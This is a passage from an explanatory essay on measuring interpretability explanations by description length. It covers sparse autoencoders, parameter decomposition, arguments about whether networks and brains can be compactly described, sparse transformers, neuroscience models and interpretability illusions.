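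For the network that adds modulo 113, a table of its answers to all 12,769 pairs of inputs takes about 87,000 bits, at 6.82 bits per answer. In Python, the rule "add and take the remainder" is (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character. If the network got ten pairs wrong, the message would also have to list ten exceptions. Each would take 13.6 bits to name the pair and 6.8 bits to give the network's answer, so all ten would take about 205 bits. The rule with its exceptions would still be about 300 times shorter than the table.

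### What the addition network's explanations compress

The rule compresses the network's behaviour very well but gives no information about its mechanism, because any system that adds modulo 113 follows the same rule, including one that looks up every answer in a stored table. The explanation in terms of cosines at five frequencies is longer: a Python expression that scores every candidate with the five cosines and picks the best one takes about 80 characters, or 650 bits. The rule would therefore be much better if the aim were to compress the answers.

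But other things one might want to compress are much bigger than the table of answers. The sizes below follow from the network's layer sizes, with 32 bits for every number except the answers.

| What one writes out in full | How many numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The answers to all pairs | 12,769 | 87,000 |
| The network's weights | about 226,000 | 7 million |
| The activations of its 512 hidden units on all pairs | 6.5 million | 209 million |
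| The multiplications in the full trace | over 3 billion | about 100 billion |

Unlike the rule, the frequency account makes some weights more likely than others, so it saves bits in describing them. The network's first step is a table that turns each of the 113 input numbers into 128 values, so it has 14,464 weights. If each column of the table were exactly a mixture of five cosine waves and five sine waves, ten numbers would describe it instead of 113, and the whole table would shrink to 1,280 numbers. That would save about 420,000 bits, and the explanation itself takes 650 bits to state. The real columns only approximate such mixtures, so corrections would reduce the saving.

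Which explanation is more compact therefore depends on whether we are compressing the behaviour, the internal activity, the weights or the full trace, and a claim of compactness is incomplete without specifying which. The compact proofs used on the permutation networks are compact relative to the trace, since the alternative is to run every input.

### Counting features or counting bits

Interpretability researchers encountered the difference between counting entities and counting bits when they began to use sparse autoencoders. They usually judged an autoencoder by how well it reconstructed the activations and by L₀, the average number of features active per input. L₀ is a parsimony count, and it favours ever larger dictionaries. If a dictionary has a separate feature for every possible input, only one feature is active at a time and L₀ reaches its minimum of 1, but the dictionary is just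 a copy of the data.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. For a dictionary of D features, with B bits to record how strongly each active feature fires, the description length for one input is at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify which feature is active, and it rises as the dictionary grows. Enlarging the dictionary therefore shortens the description only if it reduces the number of active features enough to offset the extra bits needed for each.

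They applied the formula to one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using 7 bits per activation. The figures are for a single token, which is a word or piece of a word.

| Description of the layer's activity | Active items | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
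| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but their formula yields about 2,006. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two descriptions lose no information.

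The figures also exclude the bits needed to send the dictionary, because it only has to be sent once. This is reasonable for the real autoencoder, whose dictionary has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 150 million bits at 8 bits each. At a saving of nearly 4,000 bits per token, the autoencoder makes up for those bits after about 39,000 tokens. But the exclusion is unreasonable for the last row, because nobody could send a dictionary with more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

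Counting bits also gives a rule for when to split a feature. As dictionaries grow, autoencoders often replace one feature with several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-feature version always has the lower L₀, here 0.19 against 0.20. But transmitting which features are active takes 0.95 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature version, so the split isn't worthwhile. If A and B instead occurred together in 9% of inputs, the three features would take only 0.60 bits, and the split would be worthwhile.

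To see what the principle selects, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features produced small fragments of digits. Very wide ones produced features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose features resembled pen strokes and could be used in several digits. This is encouraging because people also describe digits in terms of strokes, but handwritten digits are much simpler than the activations of a language model.

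### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition methods try to describe a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders describe its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first parameter decomposition method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and looked for component vectors that add up to it. They wanted the network to need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component to be simple, which they measured roughly by how many independent directions its matrices act on.

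Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many units in several layers, but they hope to find a single component that holds it. Removing that component would then change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise. A unit-by-unit description would be just as accurate but needlessly long. They tested their method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

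The original method was too expensive for real language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version, which breaks each weight matrix into simpler pieces and removes random combinations of them to find out which ones matter. The next version reached a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces of the form

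W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece detects one pattern, v_c, in its input and writes one pattern, u_c, to its output. About 10,000 pieces had an effect, and on average the model used 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

The 205 pieces contain at most 790,000 numbers, under 3% of the 28 million decomposed weights. But the full set of pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers. The decomposition therefore compresses the part of the weights that matters for any one input, but may not compress the weights as a whole.

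The second part of the message is also large. When the model ran with only the pieces that the method marked as important, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Counting pieces has the same weakness as counting features. In some decompositions, a single piece was used in two unrelated computations, which kept the count low without making anything simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty for frequent use, so that one piece used half the time is penalised more than two pieces used a quarter of the time each. They justify the penalty by description length, arguing that errors in a frequently used piece have a larger effect, so its description needs more bits of precision.

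They regard a short list of the weights in use as a stand-in for the real target, a short description of what the network computes with those weights. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

A mathematical description can be short and still mean nothing to the person reading it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include this difficulty in the bit count. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box stands for a mathematical function. An interpretation assigns a meaning to each box, and that meaning has to agree with what the box's function does. The description length is then

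L = L(wiring) + Σ L(box) + L(interpretation)

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the boxes. It depends only on the network and the chosen code. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect the boxes' functions to concepts the interpreter already has, so it varies from person to person.

Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Drawn as a single box with one wire in and one out, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits to describe. A second diagram sends half the inputs through a shared bottleneck and has separate boxes for animals and colours, which reduces the total to 1,824 bits. In that diagram, the colour box still takes input from the bottleneck that the animal box uses. Removing that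 connection produces a third diagram that takes 1,744 bits and has two separate mechanisms, so in this case the diagram with the shortest description is also the easiest to understand.

Gauderis and colleagues then ask when a shorter diagram gives a better explanation in general. Let R and I be the representation and interpretation costs of the original diagram, and R′ and I′ those of the new one. According to their parsimony criterion, the new diagram is at least as good if and only if

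R − R′ ≥ I′ − I

This means that the representation must shrink by at least as many bits as the interpretation grows. The result assumes that both diagrams compute the same function and that the interpreter assigns meanings to functions in the same way for both. Given the definitions, the condition is just a rearrangement of R′ + I′ ≤ R + I. Gauderis and colleagues also prove that the total, R + I, is an upper limit on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, but reducing the total doesn't guarantee that this length falls too.

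Researchers would like a stronger result that lets them compress the representation automatically and always get a better explanation. Gauderis and colleagues prove this for codes they call comonotonic, in which a diagram with a shorter code is never harder to interpret than one with a longer code. The proof follows easily from that definition, but showing that a given code is comonotonic amounts to showing that compression and understanding go together. The code in their own worked example is not comonotonic. They cite earlier work in which compression did produce interpretable parts, but ran no experiments of their own on trained networks. They identify the assumption the whole approach needs but do not establish how often it holds.

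### Does a zip file explain anything?

One objection to measuring explanations by length is that a zip file of a network's weights is shorter than the weights and loses no information, but explains nothing. The program that trained the addition network is an even stronger example. Running it again with the same random seed, software and hardware reproduces the weights exactly. Leaving aside the software libraries it relies on, such a program might be 10,000 characters long, or 80,000 bits, against 7 million for the weights. By Kolmogorov's measure it is an excellent description of the weights, far better than the frequency account, which doesn't specify their exact values. But the program describes how the weights were produced, and someone who wanted to know how the network adds would learn nothing from it about the circles the network uses.

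One reply is to require that a person can understand each part of a description separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A zip file fails this test because the meaning of each stretch depends on what came before it, and changing one bit can garble everything that follows. The features of a sparse autoencoder pass more easily, since each adds its own fixed vector to the total.

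Gauderis and colleagues can reply that a zip file shortens the representation but raises the interpretation cost, because nobody can connect its parts to familiar concepts without unzipping it first.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a counterexample that is harder to exclude, because it has separate parts and uses very few of them. For each training input, one could invent a component that produces the right output and declare all the others unimportant. Only one component would be active on each input, and the outputs would match perfectly, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that anyone could write without examining the network's internals.

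They exclude lookup tables by requiring that the components declared unimportant for an input make no difference to it, whichever of them are removed or left in. In a lookup table, leaving in the components for other inputs would disrupt the answer. Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. They searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some of those combinations matter a great deal. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a search for the worst case can add up many tiny effects that normally cancel out.

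Independent additivity and the rule about unimportant components have nothing to do with length. Gauderis and colleagues do measure length, but they count the bits a person needs to understand a description as well as the bits in the description itself. All of these researchers therefore accept that a short description of a network may fail to explain it. This fits how most of them use the measure, which is to start from descriptions that already divide a network into working parts and prefer the shorter ones.

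### The choice of language

The rule for modular addition took nine characters because Python has a symbol for remainders. In a language without one, the rule would take a few dozen characters. Someone could also design a language in which a single symbol stands for the entire frequency account, which would make that account one character long.

For Kolmogorov complexity, there is a standard reply. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by means of a translating program, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount:

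| K_U(x) − K_V(x) | ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two languages U and V, not on x. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters when the lengths run to millions of bits, but it can easily reverse a comparison between 72 bits and 650. Explanations that people can read are usually short, so the choice of language matters most for them.

It is sensible to fix the language before comparing explanations, and to add to each explanation's length any definitions it needs that the language lacks. If the language had no cosines, the frequency account would have to include a definition of them, which would take perhaps a few hundred bits. That is small compared with the roughly 420,000 bits the account saves on the network's first table of weights. Savings this large remain under almost any reasonable change of language.

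The length of an explanation also depends on background knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know the vocabulary needs the terms defined. Gauderis and colleagues accept that length depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. They add that the standard measures assume an interpreter with unlimited computing power, which is a poor assumption for people. For example, a network's weights, with instructions for running it, are a short description of its full trace, but a person could not work out that trace by hand in a lifetime.

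In the dispute over the permutation networks, the length of each explanation depends on what the reader already knows. A mathematician who knows representation theory can state the matrix account in a line or two, but someone who doesn't know it needs several pages of definitions first. The coset account requires less preparation, so comparing the lengths of the two statements would mostly measure what the reader had already studied.

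## Can a brain or a large network be described compactly at all?

Measuring the length of explanations is useful only if short explanations exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubted that there is a short description of how a trained image-recognition network works, let alone of how a brain does.

### From a hundred lines to millions of weights

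A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, and students can learn to understand that code in an ordinary course. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and calculate any activation. But according to Lillicrap and Kording, in 2019 nobody could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They concluded that understanding requires a compact description, at least for the people who have tried so far. People who know the compact training code can adapt it to new problems, while the weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

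Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to show why a network's weights might have no compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has some 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, with about 100 options at each of 800 moves, and nobody has reduced strong play to a short list of rules. The rules of good play in Go have a heavy tail, meaning that after a player learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. A network that plays well has to contain that information, so its weights should be hard to compress.

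Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and they couldn't derive all this from a short rule. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and by one estimate they store about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language alone. Attempts to shrink image-recognition networks had mostly stalled at around 100,000 parameters by 2019, and people could not understand how the shrunken networks worked either.

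Lillicrap and Kording expect the same difficulty with brains, because brains also learn from the world by changing the strengths of their connections. Many neuroscientists hope for a description at a level between single cells and behaviour, and Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and bear traces of experience going back to birth. They suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The instructions for building a brain that can learn have to fit into the genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), and they expect the part that matters to be much smaller.

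### From a terabyte to a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar case about current AI systems in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could keep in mind would therefore have to be about a billion times shorter than the weights. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job.

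A one-paragraph explanation of a network might cover the typical cases, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think it would omit the rare ones, where the risks often lie. In a two-part code, such a short explanation would need an enormous list of corrections, and those corrections would matter most for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing molecules. They favour representation engineering, a method they have worked on. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

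A model's size is weak evidence of how long its shortest explanation is. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 7 million bits of weights, but its algorithm takes about 650 bits to state. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that single components reveal little, but it also suggests that the weights are partly redundant and can therefore be compressed. The argument from the complexity of the world is stronger, because no compression can remove facts a model needs that don't follow from anything else.

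### Knowledge and the use of knowledge

A system can contain incompressible knowledge and still have a simple mechanism. Nobody can compress a telephone directory much, but a program that uses one is easy to describe. It finds the name in an alphabetical list and returns the number next to it. Similarly, a network's facts about balloons may be incompressible even though its way of retrieving and combining facts is simple to describe. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this when they suggest dividing theories of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. But they rule out a compact description that could perform the brain's tasks in complicated domains. This is a serious problem for Cao and Yamins, who require a mechanistic model to be runnable, but less of one for people who accept an explanation that refers to stored facts without listing them.

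Some behaviours also need little knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording expect us to find good models of the reflex that steadies our eyes as we move our heads, and the line attractor that holds the eyes still is a similar case. A single behaviour can therefore have a short mechanistic description even if the whole brain does not.

Whether researchers can study that mechanism separately depends on how strongly it interacts with everything else. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them, so that each part behaves almost independently. Parker (2022) argues in *Neurobiological reduction* that nervous systems mostly don't meet this condition, because they have so many parallel and feedback connections that each component's activity depends on many others. Silencing one cell can change the activity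 of cells that play no part in the behaviour under study.

### Training a network to be simpler

Engineers can train an artificial network to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few channels, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many units.

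They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86% when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary networks, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without it.

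One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are units or channels that carry information, and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The four main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so the circuit is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the network.

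Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one opening bracket among 10 tokens. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, making the model close a simple list twice. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that compression loses the rare cases, but here researchers used a compact explanation to find some.

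Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. For a network of a given total size, increasing sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading systems.

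Gao and colleagues also interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was less tidy than the quotation-mark circuit, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network. They concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This makes sparse networks easier to read, but the explanations of all the weights would together be at least as long as the list of weights, so someone would still have to summarise them.

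A sparse model is also a different network from the dense models people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then translated that change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they describe the results as preliminary.

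### Compact laws of learning

Lillicrap and Kording expected to find compact descriptions in the rules of learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect evidence that training does follow simple laws, and they call the emerging theory learning mechanics. The best-known laws relate a network's error on new data to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. For computation C, the law has the form

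L ≈ a C^(−α)

where L is the error, and a and α are constants for a given family of networks. If α is 0.05, for instance, using ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. The law applies to networks with enormous numbers of weights without mentioning any of them individually.

Another law concerns how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. Suppose that in one direction the error is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. With a learning rate of η, one step gives

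x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther away than it started. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed close to it, and training did not break down. Theorists can now explain why it stays there: overshooting moves the weights towards flatter regions. They understand less well why the curvature rises in the first place.

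The comparison with gases works better for these laws than for trained brains, because the laws describe aggregates over many weights or inputs. But they don't explain how a trained network distinguishes cats from dogs. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of training is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

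Learning mechanics might also explain why training produces particular mechanisms, such as the circles in the addition network. Theorists have begun to study this in small networks. For large networks, no existing theory can reliably predict even the exponent α from the data and the network's design.

### Almost fifty equations

Neuroscientists have tried both building detailed models and simplifying them. Greenberg and Manor (2005), in *Synaptic depression in conjunction with A-current channels promote phase constancy*, simulated the circuit that drives the stomach rhythm of crustaceans. They asked how two neurons keep the same relative timing when the rhythm changes speed. If the cycle lengthens from one second to two, a neuron that fires a third of the way through must double its delay, from a third of a second to two-thirds.

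They examined two possible causes. Synaptic depression is the temporary weakening of a synapse through use, and the A-current is a brief flow of potassium ions that can delay a neuron's firing. They set up the model so that neither alone could keep the timing constant, and found that the two together did so over a wide range of speeds.

According to Parker, their model had five types of neuron and almost 50 coupled differential equations, and was too complex for them to explain how the effect came about. They therefore went back to a reduced model, which they said emphasised a result "difficult to discern in the detailed model because of its complexity". The basic idea takes only a few sentences to explain. A slower rhythm gives the synapse more time to recover, so it inhibits the next neuron more strongly. Stronger inhibition leaves more A-current available afterwards, which delays the neuron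 for longer.

*The activity phase of postsynaptic neurons in a simplified rhythmic network* needs only two neurons, one inhibiting the other, to derive a formula for the timing. The detailed model was still useful because it showed that the effect could occur in a realistic circuit, which a two-neuron model can't establish.

### Compressing the visual cortex

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) compressed a large model of neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual pathway, in macaque monkeys. They first built a network with 60 million parameters that predicted the neurons' responses to images well, alternating between collecting data and training. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it and removed the parts that were not needed. The compact models had about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the large network,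 with comparable accuracy.

Nearly all of the original parameters were therefore unnecessary for predicting these neurons, which is another reason not to infer complexity from size. But 12,000 numbers are still too many for a person to understand without further analysis, and the models cover only one area of the brain.

### Two variables for a monkey's choices

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) started with very small networks and trained them to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward tasks. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they feed their activity back into themselves, so they can carry information from one trial to the next. In one task, a monkey chooses between two options, and the option that is rewarded more often changes without warning. On each trial, the network receives the previous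 choice and its outcome, and gives a probability for the next choice.

A network with two units best predicted the two monkeys' choices. In a harder task with 17 mice, the best network had four units. The small networks matched larger ones and outperformed every conventional model with the same number of internal variables. In the three human tasks, which had between 918 and 1,961 participants and offered more options, the best networks had 5 to 20 units.

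Networks this small are easy to analyse. If a network has one internal variable, that variable determines its current preference between options A₁ and A₂:

L(t) = log [ P(A₁) / P(A₂) ]

L is zero when the network is equally likely to choose either action and positive when it is more likely to choose A₁. Plotting the change in L against its starting value, for each combination of choice and reward, shows the whole strategy on one graph. These plots revealed patterns that conventional models had missed, including varying learning rates and a state-dependent tendency to repeat choices.

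These networks are compact in variables but not in parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a conventional model has 2 to 10. The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they outperformed the conventional models. To reduce this number, Li and colleagues first trained a large network on all the animals, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one animal. For a representative mouse, the small network needed only 350 trials.

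Their results show that some behaviour has a compact description, but not how the brain produces it. A two-variable network that fits a monkey's behaviour well is no evidence that the monkey's brain contains two corresponding quantities. Under Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, the network would be a mechanistic explanation only if that correspondence held. The animal tasks also have only two options, so even Lillicrap and Kording could expect them to be compressible.

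### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Greenberg and Manor's use of a reduced model is relevant to a dispute among philosophers. In defending the mapping requirement, Kaplan suggested that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. By that standard, the model with almost 50 equations would seem to be a better explanation than the reduced one, even though its creators found it harder to understand.

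Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) that leaving out details about the parts can improve an explanation by showing what their organisation does. They discussed network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in gene networks. In one motif, gene X activates genes Y and Z, but Z switches on only when both X and Y are active. Because Y takes time to build up, a brief signal from X ends before Z can respond, while a longer one activates Z. Any parts connected in this way, with a similar delay, would filter out brief signals, so describing the chemistry of particular genes would add nothing to this explanation.

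Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), defended explanations that leave out even more of the mechanism. One of her main examples is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined input of a group of neurons. In a simple form,

Rᵢ = Dᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ Dⱼ)

where Dᵢ is the neuron's own input, the sum runs over the whole group, and σ is a constant that limits the response to weak inputs. If σ is 1 and a neuron has an input of 9 while the others have none, its response is 0.9. If the others have a combined input of 90, its response falls to 0.09. Neuroscientists have found this computation in several brain systems, apparently with different biological mechanisms. Chirimuuta argued that one can explain why it is so common by showing that it encodes information efficiently, and that the details of any one mechanism would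 not improve that explanation.

Craver and Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that mechanists want only the relevant details, not all of them. A detail is relevant if it makes a difference to whether one thing happens rather than another, and a complete explanation of that contrast includes all the relevant details and nothing else. The chemistry of the genes makes no difference to whether the motif ignores brief signals, provided the connections and the delay stay the same, so leaving it out doesn't make the explanation less complete. Craver and Kaplan can therefore agree with Levy and Bechtel on this example. They can also say that Chirimuuta is explaining why many systems use normalisation, which is a different question from how one of them carries it out.

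The disagreement is harder to resolve when many details each make a small difference. If a million weights each slightly affect whether a network answers "cat" or "dog", all of them are relevant, and a complete explanation by Craver and Kaplan's standard could be almost as long as a full description of the network. They can accept this and say that a shorter account is easier to use but less complete. Someone who thinks Greenberg and Manor's reduced model explained the rhythm better will reply that leaving out details can improve an explanation, even when those details make a difference.

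## Does the explanation still hold in new cases?

A short explanation leaves out details that made little difference in the cases studied, but those details may matter in other cases. Other cases can differ in many ways, as one well-known explanation illustrates. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, predicts "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They described the circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

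### Five kinds of new case

The easiest test uses fresh inputs of the same kind, such as the same sentence with other names and places. A harder one uses inputs of a different kind, such as a sentence that mentions both names twice. Researchers can also change parts of the network that nobody changed while building the explanation. They can test the explanation on other networks, produced by running the same training program from different random weights, much as neuroscientists can test theirs on another animal. They can also check whether the explanation helps with other tasks.

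Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. The frequency account of the addition network covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers, so there are no new inputs left to test it on. But a second network, trained from another random start, may add differently.

### Predictions that survive intervention

On one influential view, a causal explanation is a prediction that stays true under intervention. The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. The drug can also cause headaches, so a program trained on patients' records might learn to use headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve. If the patients take Tylenol, that prediction fails because their headaches go away while their Parkinson's symptoms stay relieved, but the prediction from dopamine levels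 still holds.

Write Y for the relief, X for whatever we predict it from, and e for the circumstances, such as whether patients took Tylenol. The prediction is invariant if

P(Y | X, e) = P(Y | X)

for every e under consideration. This is true when X is the dopamine level and false when X is the headache. The interventions must not act directly on Y, because a second drug that relieved the symptoms by another route would upset the dopamine prediction too.

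Invariance alone doesn't reveal a mechanism's parts. Higher dopamine might bring relief in every trial without anyone learning which cells respond or how they are connected. Researchers have to measure and manipulate the components to learn that, as The Transmitter points out. Accurate predictions can't replace this work. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes networks that predicted the paths of planets accurately, but researchers who examined their activations found that the networks had not learned Newton's mechanics.

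For a mechanistic explanation, X must therefore include the states of the parts, and e must include changes to them. These changes must also distinguish between rival explanations, which the interventions used to defend the coset account could not do.

### Why short explanations are safer

A standard result in learning theory links compactness to generalisation. Suppose an explanation predicts a network's answers, takes L bits to state in a language chosen beforehand, and is right about all of n independent random examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, its error rate on all inputs of that kind is at most

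(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

If an explanation is wrong about more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it gets n random inputs all right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are only 2^L strings of L bits, so the chance that any bad explanation of that length fits all the examples is at most 2^L e^(−εn). Setting this equal to d and solving for ε proves the bound. There are fewer short explanations than long ones, so there is less chance that a bad short one fits by luck.

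With 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, an explanation of 200 bits has an error rate of at most about 1.4%. For an explanation of 20,000 bits, the bound is 139%, which is no guarantee. The longer explanation may still be right, but its fit to those examples is not enough to show that.

Fresh data can limit the error rate more tightly than compactness can. If researchers settle on an explanation before they collect the 10,000 examples, they test only one candidate instead of 2^L. The term containing L disappears, and a perfect score limits the error rate to 0.03%, however long the explanation is. Compactness matters most when researchers have used all their data to build the explanation.

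Most explanations of real networks fit with some error. For these, a weaker bound adds √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n] to the error rate on the examples. For a 200-bit explanation and 10,000 examples, that adds 8.4 percentage points.

Both bounds apply only to inputs of the same kind as the examples, and only to predictions of behaviour. Two explanations that always predict the same answers have the same error rate, even if only one describes what happens inside the network.

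### A unit with three meanings

To learn what a unit represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the unit represents.

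Unit 221 was typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections of text. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units, 82% of the sets from random mixtures of units, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a unit was one of the network's working parts.

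This happens partly because BERT produces similar activations for sentences with similar content. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space. The ten sentences that score highest along any direction are often close together, so they tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents.

Some meanings did hold up. Within a single collection, about a quarter of the pairs of a unit and a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

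Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from at least two parts of a varied collection of text, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a unit's highest activations came from only one type of text.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

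Researchers also make activations easier to read by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put such simplified activations back into the network and checked whether it still behaved like the original.

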